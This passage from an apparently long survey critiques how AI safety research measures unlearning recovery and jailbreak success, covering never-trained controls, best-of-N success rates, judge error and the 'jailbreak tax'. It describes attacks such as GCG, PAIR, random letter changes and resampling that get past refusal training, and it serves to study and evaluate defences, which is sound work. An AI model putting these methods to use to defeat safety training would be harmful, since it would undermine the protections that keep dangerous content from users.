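Dividing by the original score measures how useful the retrained model would be to an attacker. Dividing by the amount lost measures how much of the apparent forgetting the test reversed, but this rate is unstable when little was lost. For example, a model that goes from 64% to 62% and back to 63% has recovered half of its loss by gaining one percentage point. The experiment shows that a rate below 100% doesn't prove that knowledge was removed, since none had been removed in this case.

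Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. An 88% rate on an original score of 64% would mean an accuracy of 56%, or 80% of the original score above chance, so the conclusion that most of the knowledge remained holds with either denominator. For random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, the rate stayed high with one method but was under 35% with the other two. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect.

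Others found that even less retraining could restore most of the lost accuracy. In one experiment, unlearning dangerous biology cut a model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the loss.

### Tests that teach, and the never-trained control

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some of these tests put knowledge into the model instead of uncovering it. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU questions were written and so could not have known the answers. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. They attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the dataset. Because there are ten questions about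 each author, facts learned from some may also have helped with others about the same person. Either way, a researcher who ran this test on an unlearned model would have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. An earlier attack optimised a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. They calculate that storing 55% of the answers takes about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. Allowing for guesses strengthens their argument, because storing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest also gives 55% and takes only 1,040 bits. But the string's capacity to hold the answers is weak evidence that it contains them, because the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied hundreds of other answers.

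Their experiment is more useful than the calculation. They overtrained a small Llama model on the test questions, used seven of those questions to optimise a string on that model, and gave the string to the ordinary version. The ordinary version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, though it had never undergone unlearning. Whether the string carried answers or just helped a small model use what it knew, a gain of 14 points cannot show whether unlearning failed.

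A never-trained control separates recovered knowledge from new knowledge. Researchers apply the same retraining or prompt to a model that never saw the forget set. If $U$, $O$ and $C$ are the accuracies of the unlearned model, the original and the control, all after the same test, the share of the knowledge that survived is roughly

$$\frac{U-C}{O-C}.$$

Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% and the original 64%. If the control reaches 31%, the share is (60 − 31) ÷ (64 − 31), or 88%. If the control reaches 55%, the share is (60 − 55) ÷ (64 − 55), or 56%. A test is a poor one when the control does nearly as well as the original, because the denominator is so small that a few questions could change the result greatly.

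Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays in their dataset. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, about six points above chance. That figure is the best result from several learning rates and stopping points, so part of the difference may be luck. They had no such control for facts from the original training, so the 88% figure depends on their argument that the facts are independent, which is convincing for the dates of unrelated events.

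Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, and using a retrained model as the control can change the conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied two relearning tests to models retrained without one class of image, for ten different classes. The original model averaged 85% accuracy on those classes. The retrained models started at 0%, but an earlier test raised their average to 70%, and the paper's own test raised it to 23%. If recovery were measured as a share of the original accuracy, the earlier test would appear to recover 82% of knowledge that these models never had.

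Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested what information remains in a classifier's internal activations after unlearning. They froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new one trained on all the classes, including the forgotten one. These are some of their results for one forgotten class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | With a new final layer |
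|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Never trained on the class | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% |

If the baseline is zero, all three methods seem to have hidden the class without removing it. But only SalUn clearly left something behind when compared with the control, a model that never saw the class. The other two scored slightly or substantially below the control, which can recognise most of the class using general features learned from other pictures. On the larger CIFAR-100, the control even beat the original model, 85% to 75%. Gao and colleagues treat scores below the control as an improvement and propose methods that achieve them. That makes sense if the aim is to make a class hard to relearn. But if the aim is to match a model that never saw the data, these scores overshoot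 the target, much like a score below chance.

Comparing an unlearning method with a control doesn't always make the method look better. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports that after recovery attacks, all methods except fine-tuning ended up far from a retrained baseline. In *UNO* (2025), which studied image generators, all the unlearned models regained less than the control on handwritten digits but more than the control on faces.

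Large language models rarely have a true control, so researchers teach a model invented facts and train a second copy without them. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) trains the second copy on the identical sequence minus the forget set, which keeps other differences small. It also warns that comparing the two models on the questions used in training can reward leftover knowledge, so it tests on new paraphrases instead. However, the model learns these facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning is much more successful for such facts than for those learned in original training. Results from this setting, which has the best control, are therefore the most likely to overstate how well unlearning works.

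Retraining on irrelevant text is a check that takes fewer resources. In *BLUR* (2025), it raised scores on the forget set for every method tested, and even Lorem Ipsum filler text raised them marginally. Such text can't teach the missing facts, but the score measured overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the gain may reflect repaired fluency rather than recovered knowledge.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With the attack string described above, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they took the most likely answer letter and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Part of the gap may be due to guessing. A letter score of 53.9% corresponds to knowing 39% of the answers and guessing the rest, so if guessing doesn't raise the written score, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 12. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting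 results in several formats and stating an "injection budget" for how much information a test may add.

### Twelve metrics tested on models with known histories

Multiple-choice accuracy is only one way to measure forgetting. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve metrics on copies of a small Llama model. They trained 30 copies on texts containing 400 TOFU facts and 30 on similar texts without them, varying the format and wording. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. The study rated each metric by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second, where 0.5 is chance.

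They then examined about 400 unlearned models in two further ways. First, they rounded the weights to four bits. Rounding adds no knowledge, so if a metric shows more knowledge afterwards, it probably failed to detect some before. Second, they retrained the models on the forget set. Because this does add knowledge, they checked whether the score rose faster in unlearned models than in a never-trained control.

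| Metric | Separates the two groups | Stable after rounding | Stable after relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

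The two most robust metrics were extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest, and exact memorisation, which is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones, separated the two groups best but was much less reliable after relearning. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, was also much less reliable after relearning, and it failed after rounding.

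The stability scores also have a denominator problem, because each metric was scored on a different set of models. For each metric, Dorna and colleagues kept only the models that counted as unlearned by that metric, and dropped any that had lost more than 20% of their general ability. This suits someone who wants to know whether to trust a metric when it indicates that unlearning worked, but small differences between the scores mean little as a result.

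Their comparison of unlearning methods shows why more forgetting isn't always better. The model before unlearning scores 0, and higher scores mean less knowledge. A control model that was never trained on the forgotten texts scored 0.31. A method called SimNPO scored 0.32 and another, GradDiff, scored 0.97, which are 103% and 313% of the control's score. GradDiff's privacy score was almost zero because the method had changed the model so much that its behaviour on the forgotten texts no longer resembled the control's.

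Combining forgetting with other scores can hide such an overshoot or create new distortions. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) divides the accuracy lost on the forget set by the product of the accuracy lost on the retain set and on new test data. A method that loses 60 points on the forget set and 1 point on each of the other two scores 60. If one of those smaller losses is 0.1 points instead, the score is 600, and if accuracy rises slightly there, the score is negative. Dorna and colleagues use a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, which is more stable. But it rewards forgetting up to 1, so the never-trained control gets only 0.58 overall, and a method could beat it by scoring higher on forgetting than the control does, provided its privacy and utility held up.

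## Jailbreak success rates over one attempt and over hundreds

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Jailbreaks test how well that training holds. Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which, despite the name, is a share of requests and not of attacks. If a researcher tries each of $n$ harmful requests up to $K$ times, and $J_{i,t}=1$ when a judge (a person or, usually, another model) counts response $t$ to request $i$ as a success, then

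$$\text{ASR@}K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le K}J_{i,t}.$$

Suppose a researcher tries 100 requests ten times each, and 40 of the requests get exactly one harmful answer while the rest get none. Only 4% of the responses are harmful, but the attack success rate is 40% if it counts every request that got at least one harmful answer. Under that definition, trying each request an eleventh time can't lower the rate and may raise it.

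The attempts may be repeated responses to one prompt or responses to different prompts. With different prompts, researchers can pick the one that works best overall or the best one for each request. Suppose three jailbreak templates each succeed on a separate 30% of requests. The best single template scores 30%, but picking the best template for each request gives 90%. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both measures in well-known papers.

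### 392 responses against one

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who proposed a method called generation exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, its success rate was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a rival method that searches for a string of characters to append to the request.

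The two success rates are based on different numbers of responses per request. Generation exploitation drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran 500 optimisation steps, but the model then wrote only one response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, letting the judge see every response instead of only the scorer's choice made a modest difference. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests with at least one success in 392 responses.

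If each response succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance per response | 1 try | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | almost 100% |

If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.56% per response would reach 0.89 after 392 tries. GCG also spent 500 steps on each request and needs access to the model's weights, so the published numbers can't rank the two methods. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces along the way and counting a success if any of them works.

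### Requests that differ in difficulty

The formula is correct for a single request, but it fails when applied to the average success rate over many requests, because some requests are much harder than others. These three hypothetical sets of 100 requests all have an average success rate of 20% per response.

| Success rates of the requests | At least one success in 49 tries |
|---|---|
| 20 always succeed, 80 never do | 20% |
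| 50 succeed 40% of the time, 50 never do | 50% |
| All succeed 20% of the time | almost 100% |

Extra tries are wasted on requests that always succeed and on requests that never do. In general,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^K,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. For more than one try, the two sides are equal only if all requests are equally hard.

This explains a result that looked like a discovery about settings. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-response success rate of Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 0.2 at almost all of them, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as word choice became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and lifted others from practically zero to slightly above it. The average hardly moved, while the number of requests with some chance of success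 grew. So most of the apparent gain from choosing the right setting came from combining a random setting with many tries. (The smaller 7B model did show a clearer rise in its single-response rate.)

Applying the formula to each request separately is better, but still goes wrong if each rate is estimated from few tries. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 tries. A researcher would then estimate its rate as zero and predict that it never succeeds, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

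Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error. One of their attacks randomly changes the letters of a request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 93% of 159 requests within 1,000 tries. The request-by-request formula, applied to the results of 100 tries, predicted 77%, while their own method predicted 89%. Their method assumes that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This implies that the share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ when the number of tries $N$ is large. The exponent $\alpha$ is small if many requests have a success rate near zero. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the unbroken share falls from 40% to $40\%\times(100/1000)^{0.5}$, or 13%,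 after 1,000 tries. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, their method's average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler formula.

Because attacks differ in this distribution, their ranking can depend on $K$. On a single try, the random letter changes did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a model trained to write adversarial strings. They overtook it at 15 tries, and by 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

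### Asking again without an attack

If repeated tries raise the success rate of any method, the natural baseline for a jailbreak is the plain request, repeated just as often. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but their baseline was a single response to each plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a highly random setting, and got a success rate of 0.83. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, give or take 0.04, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The comparison is inexact because the two teams used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses.

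Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at the default setting of a popular program for running open models. Llama 2 7B answered none of 50 harmful requests when asked each one once. The team then collected 100 responses to each unaltered request and used three judges to evaluate them.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
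|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model following a written rubric | 50% |

An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The 0% and the 50% are compatible. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success on every request, half of the requests would succeed within 100 tries, but 50 single tries would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

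Evaluating an attack therefore requires two baselines, one response to the plain request and $K$ responses to it. The difference between the baselines measures the effect of asking repeatedly, and the difference between the $K$-response baseline and the attack measures what the attack adds. Chouldechova and colleagues also propose a harder baseline, which randomly changes letters in the request on every try.

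### Requests that succeed because they are harmless

Some requests in these benchmarks need no jailbreak because they are fine to answer. Chu and colleagues' one-response baselines ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition".

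Harmless requests in a test set raise every attack's success rate and make attacks look more alike. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and always get an answer, which counts as a success. If one attack succeeds on 20% of the other 70 requests and another succeeds on 40%, their reported rates are 44% and 58%. The second attack is twice as effective on the harmful requests but appears only about a third better.

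Checking each request against a written policy before running anything avoids two problems with dropping every request that the model answers without an attack. Dropping those requests does fix the subset beforehand, but it removes harmful requests that the model wrongly answers, which are the clearest failures of its training. It also keeps requests that the model refused only by luck, which correspond to the lucky guesses in the unlearning tests.

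### Judge error

Judges make two kinds of mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags (the true-positive rate), and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags (the false-positive rate). For one response per request, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

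| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

If the judge's true and false positive rates are known, the true success rate is (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both systems in the invented example. TPR and FPR must be measured separately on each system's responses, because the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't show that its error rates differ between systems. The problem also appears in a published comparison, where a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

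Error rates also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate (96.0%) when they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and the lowest (2.7%) when they used the Qwen3 judge. They read the 50 responses to this attack that a scoring model had picked for one of the models, and 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. An attack that wraps requests in nested fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37% with the Qwen3 judge.

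Correcting a jailbreak success rate for the judge's precision accounts for responses wrongly flagged as harmful, but not for harmful responses the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this correction. It found that a dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the true-positive rate). Chat models used as judges had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. On a set with 100 truly harmful responses, the classifier would flag about 117, and the chat model with the lowest recall would flag 6 or 7. Multiplying by precision lowers the classifier's count to 97, close to the true number, but leaves the chat model's at 6. Dividing the result by recall would correct both counts.

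False positives add up over many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-0.01)^K$, the same formula as for real successes. That chance is 39.5% after 50 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 98% after 392. This judge would pass most validation tests, but over hundreds of attempts it could make a perfectly safe model look almost completely vulnerable.

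The same arithmetic makes the caveat about judges in the resampling experiment more serious. A false-positive rate of 3.5% would produce a measured success rate of 0.83 after 50 tries even if no answer were harmful, and very random settings tend to produce garbled text that judges may misread. The 42% from the informal manual check at an ordinary setting is better evidence that asking again works.

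Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 responses to attacks that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that the first judge flagged. The set leaves out those it passed as safe, including the plain refusals that make up most responses and are easy to classify. Accuracy over all responses would be much higher, but best-of-many scores depend on the flagged ones.

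In one of their comparisons, random letter changes, which could use up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. They advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of flagged responses are harmful, one flag gives 20% confidence that the model has given a harmful answer. Ten flags give 89% if the judge's errors are independent, but still only 20% if all ten are copies of the same response.

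### Equal budgets

The most direct way to correct for unequal numbers of tries is to give every attack the same number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks at up to 100 calls to the model under attack, counting every response, including refusals and responses to warm-up queries. These are the results for two of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | 5 calls | 100 calls |
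|---|---|---|
| TAP (a second model searches a tree of rewritten requests) | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N (random letter changes) | 43.5% | 96.0% |

The ranking of attacks reverses as the budget changes, so giving every attack the same budget doesn't settle which budget to report. He and colleagues plot the success rate at each number of calls. They also found that simple methods performed well when every attack had the same number of calls. Random letter changes reached an average success rate of 81.3% across five models within 100 calls, higher than six of the seven attacks that use a second model to write prompts.

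Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can still require different amounts of effort. He and colleagues count calls to the helper model separately, and the attack that needed the fewest calls to its target needed many to its helper. A limit on calls can also change how a method works. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks to five responses, the nested-fiction attack's success rate rose from 32% to 66% and a rewriting attack's fell from 64% to 16%. But the rewriting attack had also gone from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses alone doesn't explain the drop.

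Others measure an attack's total effort in a single unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots success against computation and reports how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. This includes the helper's work, but outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed commercial model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the expected dollar cost of finding one jailbreak that works on a set share of requests. Money is easy to understand, but because the estimate includes the price of using the model, a price cut would make the model look less secure without any change in its behaviour.

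### Success more than once

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict $k$ times in a row. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they tested. For PAIR, in which a second model revises the request after each refusal, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate did not change.

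When they removed the judge's randomness as a control, ten verdicts gave exactly the same score as one, so the drop came entirely from the judge disagreeing with itself. They present the drop as a correction for inflated scores, but it seems to correct only for this disagreement, and switching off the randomness is a simpler fix. Requiring repeated verdicts can also reject real successes. A judge that flags a harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. One multi-turn attack scored 86% with a deterministic judge and 32% with a very random judge and ten required verdicts. Without human labels, neither score is clearly right, and repeating verdicts doesn't catch a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

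A stricter version counts a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ fresh responses succeed, which happens with probability $p^k$. This is the opposite extreme from best-of-many.

| Chance per response | At least one success in 10 | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

### Charging for each extra call

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep a single score but subtract a penalty for extra calls. If $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, and $N$ is the maximum, request $i$ scores

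$$Z_i=\max\Big\{0,\;S_i-c\Big(\frac{K_i}{N}\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

With their choice of $c=0.2$, an immediate success scores 1 and a success at the limit scores 0.8.

| Model | GCG, plain → weighted | PAIR, plain → weighted | One persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

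The weighting lowers PAIR's score by exactly 20% on every model. This is the largest possible penalty, so the calculation must have counted every success as taking all 20 allowed rounds. PAIR's weighted score is therefore just its plain success rate times 0.8 and doesn't reflect how quickly the attack succeeded. On Mistral, the weighting puts PAIR behind the single rewrite, 24.8% to 25.0%, but with $c=0.19$ instead of $0.2$, PAIR would stay ahead at 25.1%.

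The limit $N$ also differs between attacks. PAIR receives the full penalty for a success at the twentieth call, while GCG, with a limit of 250, would lose about a tenth of a percentage point. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the plain rate next to the weighted one, which at least lets readers undo the weighting. A curve of success against the number of calls is more useful because readers can apply whatever penalty they think is realistic.

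### When to report the best of many

A best-of-many figure is right for a persistent attacker who can automate the tries, recognise a success and stop at the first one. Feng and colleagues argue that such attackers are realistic and that single-try tests therefore understate the risk. The number of tries in the test should match the number the attacker could make. Someone running an open model at home is limited only by computing costs, but He and colleagues point out that commercial providers restrict the rate of queries and suspend accounts, so 20 calls may be more realistic than 10,000.

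The figure also applies only if the attacker can pick out the successful response as well as the judge can. That is plausible for abusive text, but less so for technical instructions, where the attacker may not know which of 392 answers is correct. Like the results at the best layer and strength in the injection experiments, the figure shows that a behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

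The average single-try rate is more useful for a provider whose users mostly ask once. A million harmful requests at an average rate of 0.1% lead to about 1,000 harmful answers, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of request. The all-succeed rate suits cases where someone shares a jailbreak prompt with people who will each try it once and expect it to work.

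## How accurate jailbroken answers are

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal training and still produce a wrong answer. Accuracy is hard to check on harmful requests because it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safety training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

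### Accuracy given success, and the tax

The experiment used multiple-choice biology questions, school mathematics problems and harder competition problems. The researchers instructed some models to refuse one of these subjects and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems with the instruction and 95.5% after the fine-tuning. The researchers then attacked these models with eight jailbreaks and graded the answers for correctness. The baseline is the original model, without the instruction or the fine-tuning.

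Write $A(p)$ for the attacked model's response to question $p$, $y$ for the correct answer, and $\bot$ for a failure to get any answer. Then

$$\text{success rate}=\Pr[A(p)\neq\bot],\qquad J=\Pr[A(p)=y\mid A(p)\neq\bot],\qquad \text{tax}=\frac{B-J}{B},$$

where $J$ is accuracy given success and $B$ is the original model's accuracy. If the original model gets 90% right and the attacked one gets 45% of its answers right, the tax is 50%.

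The tax varied widely between attacks, reaching 92% in mathematics. On school problems, the attack PAIR had a tax of 91% against the Llama model that had been told to refuse. The original model solves 93.9% of these problems, so only about 8% of the attacked model's answers were right. Other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning the refusals away, reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack that simply cancelled the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy at all, so the instruction itself had not made the model worse at the subject. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax.

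The taxes on the two subjects aren't directly comparable because, as in the unlearning tests, guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above zero. The same Llama model originally scored 79.2% on the four-option biology questions, so even an attack that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of only 68%, whereas the tax in mathematics could reach 100%.

Nikolić and colleagues compute $J$ only over successful attempts, so that it reflects the quality of an attack's answers and not how often the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack gets answers to one question in five, and those answers are as accurate as the original model's. Accuracy over all questions would fall by 80%, entirely because of refusals.

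### Answered questions and all questions

The original model's accuracy, however, covers every question, including those the attacked model refused. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the comparison makes the attack look better than it is. The following invented example uses 100 questions.

| | Original model right | Attacked model answers | Attacked model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier questions | 50 | 50 | 40 |
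| 50 harder questions | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

These counts give three different losses.

| Figure | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tax as defined above | (80% − 80%) ÷ 80% | 0% |
| Tax on matched questions | (100% − 80%) ÷ 100% | 20% |
| Loss over all questions | (80% − 40%) ÷ 80% | 50% |

The reported tax can also be too high. If the attack worked only on the 50 harder questions, and the jailbroken model got 30 of them right, the same number as the original model, the reported tax would be 25% and the matched tax would be zero.

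The matched figure is the best measure of how much an attack impairs the model, because it compares answers to the same questions. It needs no new data, since the researchers already have the original model's answers to every question. But it covers only the questions that the attack got the model to answer, so the figures for two attacks may cover different questions. A fair comparison of the attacks' effects on accuracy would use only questions that the model answered under both.

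The loss over all questions is useful for judging how much correct information an attack yields in one attempt per question. It does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, but an attacker can see a refusal and try again, whereas they may believe a wrong answer. Accuracy given success, without comparison to the original model, shows how far the attacker can trust an answer.

The reported and matched taxes converge as the success rate approaches 100%. Let $s$ be the success rate, and let $B_A$ and $B_R$ be the original model's accuracy on the questions that the attacked model answered and refused. Since $B=sB_A+(1-s)B_R$,

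$$B_A-B=(1-s)(B_A-B_R).$$

In the example, the two baselines differ by 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. If an attack succeeds 99% of the time, they can differ by at most one point. PAIR and another attack, TAP, succeeded over 99% of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the choice of baseline hardly matters for them.

The choice of which questions to count could matter for many-shot jailbreaking, which succeeded on under 20% of the biology questions with the 70B Llama model. If the jailbroken model's accuracy on those questions matched the original model's overall 79.2%, the jailbreak tax would be zero, but the jailbroken model would have answered fewer than 16% of all the questions correctly. The original model might also have answered all of those same questions correctly, in which case the tax measured on them alone would be 21%.

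*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for both denominators. The benchmark gives models harmful multi-step tasks that use simulated tools, and awards partial credit. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

| Model under attack | Refused | Score on all harmful tasks | Score on tasks not refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.7% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82% |
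| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |

Compared with its score on the harmless tasks, Claude scores about 0.1% lower on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 16% lower on all harmful tasks. GPT-4o scores 6% and 19% lower. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the attack largely preserves the models' abilities, and the scores on the tasks not refused support this. A stricter test would compare those tasks only with their harmless counterparts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses the same benchmark and also reports harm over all harmful tasks and over those the model didn't refuse.

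### What counts as an answer

Nikolić and colleagues write that a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the correct answer in the required format, but their equation counts any response other than a refusal as a success. They can't have used the first definition to calculate the tax, because accuracy among successful jailbreaks would then always be 100%, and a model that originally scored 80% would have a tax of −25%.

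They may have meant any answer in the required format, right or wrong, which would still differ from the equation. Suppose an attacked model refuses 20 of 100 questions, rambles without reaching an answer on 30, and answers 50 in the required format, 40 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 80% over the formatted answers but 50% over everything except refusals. If the original model scores 80%, the tax is zero by the first measure and 37.5% by the second. Counting only answers in the required format therefore favours attacks that often garble the output, because it removes many of their failures from the denominator.

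### The filter on reworded problems

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's own safety training. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve bombs, drugs and similar subjects, and the model refused 92.8% of them. Because rewording can spoil a problem or make it harder, they also wrote a version of each problem about harmless but equally unusual things, such as unicorns. They kept a harmful version only if the model solved the harmless version.

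This filter selects the subset before the attack and limits the result to problems that the model can solve. The original model should then score close to 100% on the harmless versions, missing only some problems that it first solved by luck. But the published baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku on those versions is 56.5%, which may come from the unfiltered problems.

The largest loss on these problems was 26%, but its meaning depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 100%, the attacked model got 74% of its answers right, but with a baseline of 56.5%, it got only 42% right. Comparing filtered attack results with the unfiltered baseline would be a mistake, because an attacked model that scored 74% would appear to have improved from 56.5%.

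### One score for refusal and quality

An earlier benchmark combines refusal and quality in a single number. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a judge model decide whether each response was a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it was. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

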